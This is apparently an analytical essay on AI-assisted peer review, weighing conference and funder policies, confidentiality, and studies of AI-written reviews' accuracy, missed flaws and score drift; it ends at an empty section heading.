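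How far this argument applies depends on whether reviewers owe a paper a reading or a judgement. ICML already requires them to read the paper under both policies. A reviewer who studies the whole paper and then edits an AI draft has done so, while one who skims it and types four dismissive lines unaided has not. If reviewers owe a judgement, the draft does harm when they adopt its points without deciding whether those points are right. A ban treats working without a model as a sign of effort. That rule is simple to state, but it misclassifies both the careful reviewer who edits a draft and the careless one who works unaided.

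It also matters to whom the reviewer owes a human judgement. Authors can waive a duty owed only to them, and most ICML authors waived part of it by allowing the permissive policy. They had no option to accept AI drafts, so their choice doesn't show how many would have. If reviewers also owe a human judgement to readers and to the field, the authors' consent isn't enough. The reviewer who feared that handing scientists' role to models would "ruin the profession" seems to hold this view. Evidence about accuracy can't refute it, but its holders have to explain why a criticism that an expert has checked, understood and adopted is still not a peer's.

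### Whether private models answer the confidentiality objection

The funders rely most on confidentiality. NIH's *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality* says that reviewers must keep applications confidential throughout, and that using AI to assist would break this obligation. The agency's 2023 notice explains that a critique of a specific application requires detailed inputs, and nobody can guarantee where the tool will send or save them, or who will see them. ISCA's *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*, written for a computer-architecture conference, add a duty to destroy copies of submissions after review, which is hard to enforce once an AI company may hold a copy.

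The danger is greatest for grant proposals, which often describe experiments that nobody has run yet and a competitor could copy. It is smaller in machine learning, where authors often post their papers online before or during review. Uploading a paper that is already online discloses little beyond the fact that someone is reviewing it.

The risks also depend on the tool. ICML's permissive policy required a "privacy-compliant" model, meaning one whose provider does not train on logged data and limits how long it keeps that data. Institutional subscriptions qualified, as did consumer accounts with training switched off and models that reviewers ran themselves. The first two keep a manuscript out of future training data, but the provider may still hold a copy for a time, so they don't fully satisfy ISCA's rule on destroying copies. With a model on the reviewer's own computer, the paper never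 reaches an outside company, so the reviewer can satisfy the rule by deleting the files and logs.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, tried a hosted model in 2026. It built its own interface inside OpenReview, the website where its reviewers already read submissions and file reviews. This kind of arrangement lets the conference choose the provider and set the terms, and authors have to trust an organisation that already has their paper. If an outside company runs the model, the contract with that company still matters. But a private or hosted model can answer most of the confidentiality objection, and NSF's rule already allows for one. NIH's ban goes further than confidentiality requires, at least for a model that runs entirely on the agency's own systems.

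A hosted model protects manuscripts only if reviewers use it instead of their own accounts, which hosting alone can't ensure. Agarwal and colleagues conceded that ICML could not realistically enforce its privacy condition. When reviewers in Kim and colleagues' survey specified a type of account, 16.2% of mentions were enterprise or university licences and 59.2% were standard versions. Some standard accounts would have met the condition and others wouldn't, depending on a setting that the survey couldn't capture.

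### What reviewers learn from reviewing

Reviewing also trains researchers. More than a third of those who answered ICML's survey had no PhD yet, and some respondents listed learning about a subfield or learning to write better reviews as goals of reviewing. Kim and colleagues cite research in other fields in which AI assistance reduced people's opportunities to develop expertise, and other research in which it helped them learn, but they note that neither effect is well understood in peer review. Among the reviewers who used a model, 38.2% reported feeling more engaged and 9.1% less, but feeling engaged doesn't show that they became better reviewers, and people judge their own learning poorly.

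The effect of a model on a reviewer's learning probably depends on the task. A student may learn an unfamiliar proof technique faster by asking a model to explain it, but a student who receives a finished list of weaknesses misses the practice of finding them. This is a problem for supporters of AI drafts, because their proposal relies on experts who can spot false or missing criticisms, and those experts learned to do so by reviewing without drafts. The argument is weaker for a professor writing their two-hundredth review, who has less to learn, and it doesn't show that authors should accept a worse review today to train the reviewer. A conference could address much of the concern by restricting drafts to experienced reviewers.

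### Where understanding ends and judging begins

ICML's permissive policy assumes that a model can explain a paper without judging it. Suppose a reviewer asks why a proof needs its second assumption, and the model replies that the proof doesn't seem to need it. The question is permitted, but the answer is a criticism of the paper. The published rules don't specify whether the reviewer should use that criticism, and ignoring it could leave a real flaw out of the review.

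Related work raises the same difficulty. Reviewers could ask a model to find earlier papers and identify overlaps with the submission, but ICML's form asks them to judge originality partly by how the work differs from the existing literature, and a list of overlaps provides much of that judgement. Agarwal and colleagues barred summaries because they conflicted with keeping human assessment central, yet a reviewer who asks twenty clarifying questions may end up with much the same thing. Kim and colleagues classed checking technical correctness as a use the policy did not explicitly address, and 40.7% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using a model for it.

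CVPR's rule restricts what reviewers may enter into a model. Reviewers know whether they have pasted in part of a submission, but they may not know whether a model's explanation has influenced their opinion. The rule also forbids some harmless help, such as translation. ICML's rule more closely follows the purpose of keeping models out of the reviewer's judgement, but it is harder to apply. Its sample workflow works better than its list of permitted questions because reviewers must write the strengths, weaknesses and verdict with the model closed. They must at least understand whatever the model contributed earlier well enough to restate it.

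### Who pays for a ban

Some respondents to ICML's survey argued that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Others thought any permission would gradually lead to full delegation, so only a complete ban made sense, even if some people broke it.

The claim that a ban penalises only the obedient is too strong. The rule evidently restrained people, since 376 reviewers cited policy as a reason for not using a model. It also shifted behaviour among reviewers whom ICML assigned to a policy at random. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the conservative policy and 35.4% under the permissive one, even though 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a model. ICML also penalised some violators heavily, rejecting 497 papers because of their violations, according to its *On Violations of LLM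 Review Policies* (2026).

Reviewers who obey a ban still lose whatever time a model would have saved them, and they have as many papers to review as colleagues who break it. Those who find it harder to write in English lose more, and a third of the survey's respondents had not spent three years at an institution that worked mainly in English. Letting reviewers state a preference reduces this loss, because those who most want to use a model can usually avoid the ban. It also gives authors who object to models a better chance of a human review, but doesn't guarantee one.

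When Kim and colleagues asked which policy respondents would prefer if reviewers did not fully comply, only 29 of the 723 who answered changed their earlier preference, while 315 explicitly kept it. Some of the 29 moved towards a complete ban and others towards broad permission. Compliance may differ at a funder such as NIH, where reviewers sign a confidentiality agreement and meet as a panel to discuss applications.

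## The case for AI reviews that stand beside or replace human ones

A venue can also send authors and editors a standalone AI review alongside the human ones, which no reviewer has to adopt. The best argument for doing so is the risk of over-reliance. If busy reviewers tend to sign AI drafts without checking them carefully, their oversight adds little, and the venue may also lose their own opinions of the paper. A labelled AI review gives authors the same criticisms and leaves reviewers free to write their own.

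Some supporters want AI reviews only as an addition to the usual human ones. Others argue that AI reviews could replace some human reviews, a claim that needs much more evidence. An extra review is worthwhile if it is useful enough to justify the time people spend reading it, even if every human review of the paper is better. Replacing a human reviewer makes sense only if the AI review also makes up for whatever that person would have contributed.

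### One AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The largest trial of an added AI review took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The conference received more than 30,000 initial submissions, about twice the previous year's number, and its reviewing committee nearly tripled to over 28,000 people. In autumn 2025 the organisers gave one AI review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review.

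*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes how the system worked. It first converted each PDF into structured text, because in early tests the model had misread equations and tables. OpenAI's GPT-5 then examined the paper in five stages:

- story: the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main claims
- presentation: clarity and organisation
- evaluations: baselines, datasets and statistics
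- correctness: equations, proofs, algorithms and figures
- significance: how the work compares with published research

Each stage received the results of the earlier ones. The model could run code to test calculations in the evaluations and correctness stages, and it could search the web in the significance stage. It then combined its findings into a review, checked it against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. Another model screened the finished reviews for offensive language, bias and clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected whatever it flagged. The run took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

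The organisers kept the AI review's role narrow. The review contained no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer. Under AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System*, people made every decision, and senior committee members were responsible for removing harmful content.

Reviewing ran in two phases. In phase 1, each paper had the AI review and at least two human reviews, and the senior members and area chairs could consult all of them when choosing which papers to advance. Papers that advanced received more human reviews. Their authors then replied to every review, including the AI one, before the reviewers and chairs discussed the paper with access to all the reviews and replies. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* doesn't specify whether phase 1 reviewers could read the AI review before submitting their own, so the pilot is weak evidence on whether a separate AI review keeps reviewers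 independent.

### What AAAI's participants thought

The organisers attached a voluntary questionnaire to every review, human or AI, and received 5,834 responses from authors and committee members. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews had better average ratings than human ones on six of nine criteria. They led by 0.67 points on identifying technical errors, 0.61 on raising points the respondent had not considered, and about half a point each on thoroughness and on suggestions for presentation and research design. But respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38), to make technical errors of their own (0.22) and to include wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

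In the pilot, 53.9% of those who answered questions about the AI reviews alone found them useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Among authors, 34.4% agreed that it raised important points the human reviews had omitted, and 37.6% disagreed.

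These figures come from a small, self-selected group. Authors returned 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, so they cover at most 2.5% of the papers. The overall averages also compare different mixes of people, since committee members supplied 71% of the responses about AI reviews and authors supplied 65% of those about human reviews. When the researchers separated the two groups, authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

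Only 13.8% of committee members reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Supporters can take this as a sign that people kept their own judgement, but it also suggests that the AI review made little difference to most evaluations. These figures are also self-reported, and people don't always notice what has influenced them.

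In written comments, respondents complained most often that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. They also complained of nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings and a shallow grasp of the research area. The organisers' own error test also showed a weakness in judging significance. They used a language model to plant 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 63.9% of the errors, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt given the same task. The full system found about three-quarters of the errors in correctness and evaluations but only 44.8% of those in significance.

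The significance stage on its own had detected 53% of those errors, so the final review left out some flaws that the system had already found. Tighter length limits may not solve the problem of long reviews as easily as the organisers suggested. A shorter review has to leave out more, and respondents thought the system was bad at separating important points from minor ones.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details — Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) describes a planned survey on the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI-written reviews at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. The survey was to be voluntary and anonymous, with no bearing on decisions about papers. The notice, last updated in May, gives no results.

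### Authors as the people who check

When no reviewer adopts an AI review, much of the checking falls to the paper's authors, who know it best. In *To Trust or Not to Trust*, Leblanc and Picek (2026) studied how authors did this checking at LifeCLEF 2025, which runs machine-learning competitions on biodiversity data, and CVWW 2026, a computer-vision workshop. Authors received a labelled ChatGPT review along with their human reviews, and the organisers did not use the AI review in their decisions.

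Fifty-six authors from 40 papers completed a questionnaire. 83.9% found the AI review useful, 80.4% said it raised issues the human reviewers hadn't mentioned, and 82.1% used at least some of its suggestions in their final paper. Yet more than half at each venue trusted it less than the human reviews. Respondents seem to have treated it as a list of possible problems to check, which is roughly what supporters of an added review hope for.

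About half of the authors (51.8%) reported minor inaccuracies, and 16.1% reported comments that were clearly incorrect, misleading or irrelevant. One said the model had misread three equations and based much of its criticism on the mistake. Many of the problems were excessive demands. LifeCLEF papers describe entries to a competition, but the reviews called for the novelty and extra experiments expected of a standalone article. The researchers had made this worse by telling the model to "Act more like a Reviewer 2", the proverbial harsh referee, because its first reviews were too positive. At CVWW, one author's human reviewers recommended two accepts and a weak accept, while ChatGPT's verdict averaged a weak reject. An area chair who counted that verdict as one more vote could have been misled, which supports AAAI's decision to leave out scores.

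Most respondents had had their papers accepted and could ignore any comment, so a wrong one did them little harm. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, argues that such studies are therefore a poor guide to journals, where authors usually have to answer every comment. Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a single paper, and objects far less to AI reviews that authors are free to disregard. Li found no study that had tested AI reviews in an ordinary review cycle with compulsory replies.

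Authors also don't consistently prefer AI reviews. Li cites work by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, whereas AAAI's authors rated the AI reviews higher on most criteria. The quality of the human reviews may explain part of this difference, since an AI review compares better with a hurried report than with a careful one. AAAI had almost tripled its committee in a year and probably had to accept many inexperienced reviewers.

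In Leblanc and Picek's survey, 76.8% of authors also wanted venues to get explicit consent before sending a manuscript to an outside AI service. LifeCLEF had told authors about the AI review but gave them no way to opt out, and some objected. CVWW then processed only papers whose authors had opted in.

### Claude against paid experts

King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026) offers the most direct evidence for replacement. Its human reviewers worked under unusually good conditions, unlike the tired volunteers whose reviews are usually compared with AI ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to read a colleague's full draft and suggest improvements before it goes to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

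The study covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, reviewed each paper twice. In the "matched" condition, it had the same guidelines as the experts and no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had a prompt written for the task and web access, and averaged 12.4 searches per review.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the reviews without being told who wrote them. It compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). The tuned AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons. In the other two, GPT-5.5's choice changed with the order (EconoTimes, 2026, *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons*). Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs each and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

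*人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the results by area. The AI reviews won every comparison on weaknesses, methods and sources, 99% of those on figures and tables, and 92% of those on each of theory, framing and communication. Their average rating was 8.7 out of 10, against 6.0 for the experts. The gap was widest on sources (9.55 against 4.73) and on figures and tables (7.57 against 2.95), where many experts had written nothing.

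Some of this advantage comes from breadth of coverage. An expert who saw nothing wrong with the figures and so didn't comment on them would score badly in that area, even though the silence was justified. Without web access, Claude won only 62% of the comparisons on sources.

King and Worthington also checked whether the reviews were accurate about the papers. A model split each review into separate claims and compared them with the manuscript. It marked as wrong 152 of 956 claims in the human reviews (15.9%) and 57 of 1,039 in the reviews Claude wrote without tools (5.5%). It found at least one error in 64.2% of the human reviews and 37.1% of the AI ones. A typical error was to criticise a paper for lacking a robustness check that it reported in section 5. People rechecked 90 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly faulted Claude. The researchers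 also looked up 651 works that Claude had cited when it had web access, and all of them existed.

This seems to conflict with *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, in which scientists judged that AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper. One reason may be that Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the models in that study. The two studies also define errors differently. King and Worthington counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, so unverifiable claims did not count as errors. For example, a review might request a control experiment that no specialist would consider necessary. The request would pass their check because nothing in the manuscript contradicts it, but a specialist could still mark it incorrect. The low error rate shows that Claude rarely misread the papers, but it is weaker evidence that its requests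 were reasonable.

### Whether the judges favoured the machine

A language model might prefer another model's review for reasons unrelated to quality. King and Worthington tested several such explanations. Most of the results below come from 新智元's account.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reviews win | Compare only the 44 pairs of similar length | AI won all 44 |
| The judge likes AI-sounding prose | Have Claude rewrite the human reviews in an AI style, with the same arguments | No human review won; their average rating fell from 5.93 to 5.87 |
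| Weak human reviews lowered the average | Take the top-rated 40% of human reviews and the 28 pairs closest in quality | No human review won |
| Claude saw the published papers in training | Compare ratings, without web access, for papers from 2022 or earlier and from 2025–2026 | 8.2 and 8.1 |
| The result depends on one judge | Let Claude and GPT swap roles in 416 comparisons | AI won more than 90% with either judge |
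| The judge had not read the paper | Give GPT-5.5 the full manuscript | AI won at least 132 of 134 pairs |

These tests deal well with length and wording but less well with shared priorities. Li objects that AI models think alike, citing work by Baumann and colleagues. Rewriting a human review in Claude's style doesn't change which points it criticises, so GPT-5.5, as the judge, could still prefer Claude's review because it would have criticised similar points. In the study of *Nature* papers, criticisms from different AI reviewers overlapped about seven times as often as those from different human reviewers. Swapping the judge doesn't remove this problem, because both judges are language models.

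That leaves the editors as the only independent judges, and their 30 judgements covered just ten pairs of reviews. They hadn't read the manuscripts, so they could tell whether a review was clear, specific and well organised, but not whether its central criticism was right. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. The reported 87% agreement between the editors and GPT-5.5 adds no further support, because GPT-5.5 always favoured the AI review and the figure therefore only restates that the editors did so in 26 of 30 judgements.

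The editors' choices and the check against the manuscripts still make it hard to dismiss Claude's reviews as merely fluent. The evidence is weaker on whether Claude focused on the most important problems, because no one who knew the papers well judged that.

It is also uncertain how far the result extends to other fields. Erz points out that the papers were almost all quantitative, though he credits the study's many robustness checks. King and Worthington themselves cite two medical comparisons with opposite results. In one, human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, which covered 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews from three AI systems above the human reviews on five of seven criteria, without knowing which were AI-written.

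### What replacement would require

RapidPeer asks its reviewers to help authors improve a draft, and the reviewers don't tell an editor whether to publish it. King and Worthington did not study whether AI reviews lead to better decisions, how much the papers improved after revision, or what would happen to a field that relied on AI reviews. Long lists of valid suggestions may be what an author wants before submission, but an editor with room for one paper in ten needs to know which problems are serious and whether the contribution is worth the space. AAAI's respondents thought AI reviews were weakest on those questions.

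Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts the result for the part of reviewing that helps authors, but wants an accountable person to decide what a journal publishes. Turner also describes a scheme that King and Worthington sketch. A journal would publish an official review prompt. Authors would use it to revise their paper, then submit the final AI review with a letter explaining any disagreements. The editor would compare that review with another AI review from a private prompt, which should make it harder for authors to tailor a paper to the public one. Human reviewers would see only the hard cases. This would save a lot of reviewing time if editors can recognise a hard case from two AI reviews, but a paper would look like an easy case if both reviews missed its main flaw.

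Whether a venue can drop a reviewer depends on how much that person would add to the other reviews, so even a clear win for AI in a head-to-head comparison doesn't show that the reviewer is unnecessary. The table extends the earlier two-checker calculation to other combinations, under the same assumptions and with nobody seeing another review before writing their own.

| Reviews of each paper | Flaws missed if each person misses 40% | Flaws missed if each person misses 70% |
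|---|---|---|
| Three people | 6% | 34% |
| Three people and one AI | 2% | 10% |
| Two people and one AI | 5% | 15% |
| One person and one AI | 12% | 21% |
| One AI | 30% | 30% |

Adding an AI review helps in both columns. Replacing one of three people also helps, because the AI misses fewer flaws than the person it replaces. Replacing two good reviewers raises the share of missed flaws from 6% to 12%, but with weak reviewers, a single AI review does slightly better than all three people. Replacement is therefore easier to defend at an overloaded conference than at a journal with careful specialists.

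An extra AI review helps less than these figures suggest if people and models miss the same flaws. If models mostly miss problems of novelty and significance that people notice, each remaining human reviewer adds more than the figures suggest. The table also excludes false criticisms, which take time to rebut whether a person or a model wrote them.

The study of *Nature* papers reached a similar position from better data. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. But the researchers limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper. AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and human reviews averaged 8.8, so a higher share of good criticisms doesn't mean the AI made more of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* concludes that AI should complement human reviewers, partly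 because a panel of similar AI reviewers would reduce the range of views.

The medical journal *NEJM AI* combines human and AI reviews to save time. It reviews selected papers within seven days on its fast track, according to Scalene, a newsletter on peer review.

### Independence, and nobody to answer

A separate AI review protects reviewers' independence best if they submit their own reports before they can read it. The editor can then compare the human and AI opinions and decide how much weight to give each, perhaps trusting the AI on a proof and the specialists on novelty. When reviewers edit AI drafts, they do this weighing themselves, without the editor seeing how.

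In the worked example from *Fighting Fire with Fire*, giving the AI's opinion a weight of 0.2 improved on three unaided reviewers. An editor who keeps the AI review separate can choose that weight. If each reviewer instead moves halfway towards the AI's opinion, the combined error rises from 0.476 to 0.62. The editor can't correct for this without knowing how far each reviewer moved, and may mistake the AI's influence on all three reports for independent agreement.

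Labelling alone doesn't guarantee independence. A reviewer who knows that the venue will run its own technical check may read the proofs less closely, even without seeing the result. Some reviewers will also keep consulting a model privately, and if it is the same one the venue uses, the editor will again see agreement that means little.

The drawback of this arrangement is that nobody has to defend the AI review. Under AAAI's rules, authors could reply to it as they would to any other review, but it stayed unchanged, and the human reviewers had to decide whether the reply answered criticisms they had not made. Authors whose papers were rejected in phase 1 could not reply, so an AI review could contribute to a rejection before anyone who knew the paper well had corrected it. The same was true of the human reviews, but their writers could at least explain them to the chairs.

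If AI reviews at AAAI contained errors as often as Claude's did in King and Worthington's check, about 8,500 papers would receive at least one claim that their own text contradicts. Human reviews might well contain more such errors, but a human reviewer can read the rebuttal and withdraw the point.

A venue could recover some of this responsibility without returning to AI drafts. After filing their own reports, reviewers could open the AI review and endorse the points they had verified. Authors would have to answer the endorsed points but could treat the AI review's other points as optional, which would also meet much of Li's objection. Like any arrangement in which reviewers write first, this would save them less time than an AI draft.

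## What AI reviews get wrong and what an expert would have to catch

An expert can catch an AI draft's false statements about the paper by checking them against the text. But even with knowledge of the field, they can't tell from the draft whether a newer version of the same model would have given a lower score, or whether the model would have reviewed the paper more harshly if its authors came from a less famous university. Someone has to compare many reviews to find faults like those.

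### False statements about the paper

Recent models make few statements that the paper under review contradicts. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review submissions to ICLR 2027 before the conference made its decisions. GPT-6.1 Sol then checked the weaknesses listed by two versions of Claude Opus against the text of 30 papers. The text supported 83% of the points from Opus 5.5 and contradicted 5%. For Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier, it supported 87% and contradicted 8%. The text neither supported nor contradicted the rest.

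Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper. At those rates, a typical list has about 22 points that the paper's text supports, one or two that it contradicts, and three that it neither supports nor contradicts. The reviewer doesn't know which points are false, so removing them means checking all 27. At three minutes a point, that takes 81 minutes, much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

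Some false statements in AI reviews are obvious once the reviewer checks the paper. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, gave two models the text of machine-learning papers without the figures, and half of the resulting reviews described the figures anyway. The models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, belong to an older generation, so the rate is out of date. A reviewer can compare such a description with the figure in seconds.

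Statements about other people's papers take longer to check. To assess an objection that earlier work already contains the main idea, the reviewer has to know that work or find it. In Guo's test, Claude versions from Opus 4.7 onwards raised the issue of novelty in 46% to 83% of their reviews, compared with at most 21% for GPT and Gemini models. The Claude models did so without web access or the papers' reference lists, which Guo had removed. An expert in the subfield may recognise a bad novelty objection at once, but someone reviewing outside their speciality probably won't.

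### True criticisms with the wrong weight

A draft can be accurate throughout and still be a poor guide to the paper. Four models reviewed a paper that had won an outstanding-paper award at ICML 2026. All four noticed the same discrepancy between its abstract and a later section, but they rated it 4, 4, 3 and 2 on ICLR's new scale, where 1 is a clear rejection and 4 a clear acceptance. GPT-6.1 Sol placed 16 of 20 award-winning papers that it did not recognise on the reject side, and Opus 5.5 did the same with 7 of 12. Award committees make mistakes too, but those are unlikely to explain this many low ratings.

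In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) asked four models, two proprietary and two open-weight (free to download), to review 200 articles that *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and 17 other journals had published that year. Of the 800 reviews, 75.6% recommended major revision or rejection. Hamroun treats this as a sign that the models can't recognise sound work. Good journals do publish flawed articles, so some of these verdicts may have been right. But one model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them, so they can't both be well calibrated.

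An expert can correct this fault from a single draft by deciding whether the discrepancy in the abstract affects the result. To do that, they need their own view of the paper, because 22 accurate complaints in a row make almost any paper look weak. Guo recommends using models to find possible problems and having people judge how much each one matters.

### Flaws the draft leaves out

An AI-drafted review doesn't show which criticisms it is missing, so much of the evidence comes from planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors, at three levels of severity, into 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, all newer than the training data of the models they tested. The errors were misquoted sources, inconsistent numbers, faulty mathematics, and general problems such as a conclusion that contradicts the abstract. Each model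 reviewed the papers once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of instructions. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, also runs code, checks equations with algebra software and opens the cited papers.

The table gives the percentage of errors each system found in the astrophysics papers.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
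| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22 | 80 | 74 | 67 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18 | 80 | 76 | 73 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9 | 56 | 33 | 49 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 21 | 79 | 55 | 58 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4 | 13 | 2 | 27 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 11 | 58 | 45 | 36 | 37 |
| Skepthical | 47 | 80 | 74 | 82 | 71 |

In referee reports written from the same request, GPT-5.5 missed about two errors in five and Gemini missed nearly nine in ten. A short list of technical problems could therefore mean that the paper is sound or that the model is bad at finding them. All three models have successors by now, so these rates are probably out of date. The size of the gap between models is a better guide to what a reviewer faces today.

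On the astrophysics papers, all but one of the systems in the table missed misquoted sources more often than any other kind of error. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 found nearly 60% of these errors when given long instructions, which Zubeldia and colleagues think is because the models know that literature better. An expert working from an AI draft in a field other than machine learning should perhaps check the citations first. False alarms were less of a problem, and most systems kept them below 10% on papers without planted errors. Language models did most of the judging in this benchmark, and the researchers compared their judgments with a human's on only one paper.

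Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each published article, and the four models detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. The older models in Alharbi's study found 12.1% of 145 errors, and 22.2% when the prompt included a one-sentence instruction to cross-check the paper. Li objects that spotting planted errors has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences, where reviewers usually ask whether the experiment addresses the hypothesis and what else could explain the result.

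*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026) avoids that objection by using weaknesses that human reviewers had actually raised. It compares reviews from up to eight models with the human reviews of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. The models included Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). Even combined, the eight models' reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses people had raised. Some of those criticisms may have been unfair, and the count excludes valid points that the models raised and people overlooked. Still, a reviewer who starts from one model's draft should expect it to miss at least a third of a human panel's concerns.

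Omissions may also explain why the two medical comparisons that King and Worthington cite disagree. Rajakumar and colleagues' study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles, which favoured human reviewers, compared the range of points raised, a measure that reveals what a review left out. Zancanaro and colleagues' study of 40 cardiology manuscripts, which favoured AI, used editors' ratings. An editor rating a report, like a reviewer working from an AI draft, sees mostly what is in it. The models and specialities also differed, so this is only one possible reason.

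### Scores that depend on the model and its version

For some time, the standard complaint about AI scores was that they were too high. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. Alharbi's two models gave about 7 to both clear rejections and clear acceptances.

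Newer versions are often too harsh instead. On 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions, Opus 4.6 placed 62% on the accept side and Opus 5.5 placed 10%, with no paper moving up between the two versions. On a sample of 60, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%. Across the whole conference, about 24% of human reviewers' ratings were on the accept side. When Guo told the models that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions, the two Opus versions still differed by 79 percentage points on a smaller set of papers.

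Part of the change comes from the criticisms. Guo removed all scores and verdicts from the reviews and had a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rate the remaining text. Sol's ratings fell on the accept side for more than a third of the Opus 4.6 critiques and 1% of the Opus 5.5 critiques. So a reviewer who ignores the recommended score and reads only the list of weaknesses still gets a harsher or milder case against the paper, depending on which model was current when they asked.

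The prompt also affects the ratings. Gemini 4 Argon placed 33% of Guo's main sample on the accept side, but in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) it was one of four AI reviewers that rated 80% to 99% of 150 papers a weak accept or better. Claude's Haiku and Sonnet accepted only 7% to 17% of the same papers. ICLR 2026 had accepted 27.4% of its submissions.

Repeating the same request changes scores much less. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland generated nearly 14,000 reviews of 200 ICLR papers, reviewing each paper ten times under identical conditions. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that GPT-6 Sol, the steadiest model, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna managed this for just over 30%. Voss regards these results as a failure of the most basic requirement, but ten matches in a row is a demanding test.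 If every paper had the same chance p of receiving its usual score on any one run, then

p¹⁰ = 0.565, so p ≈ 0.94.

On that assumption, a single run of GPT-6 Sol gives the usual score about 94% of the time. Across the models, scores stayed within one point over all ten runs for at least 91.5% of papers. Consistent scores aren't necessarily right, though. In Guo's study, GPT-6.1 Sol rated 87% of one batch a 2, which was very consistent but gave a reviewer almost no information.

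Researchers often measure how well review scores separate good papers from bad with AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Baumann and colleagues calculated it for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one human review and one that the detector Pangram had labelled as fully AI-generated. Average human scores had an AUC of 0.822, and average AI scores had an AUC of 0.710.

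That comparison somewhat favours the human scores. Area chairs had read them before deciding, so the scores influenced the decisions they were used to predict. Papers had about four reviews each, and only a fifth of reviews were AI-generated, so the human average probably combined more scores than the AI average. Human reviewers also submitted the AI-generated reviews, and may have set those scores themselves.

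Results vary widely across tests that ask a model directly for its judgment of a paper. GPT-5.5 reached 0.693 on ICLR papers in *PaperScorer* (2026). On 40 decided papers in Guo's study, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.49 with ratings and 0.66 when it estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions. Gemini 4 Argon reached 0.84 with ratings and 0.92 with percentiles. Models can evidently rank papers better than their ratings suggest, but a reviewer who sees only a rating of "2" doesn't benefit from that ability.

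### Scores that rise when a model rewrites the paper

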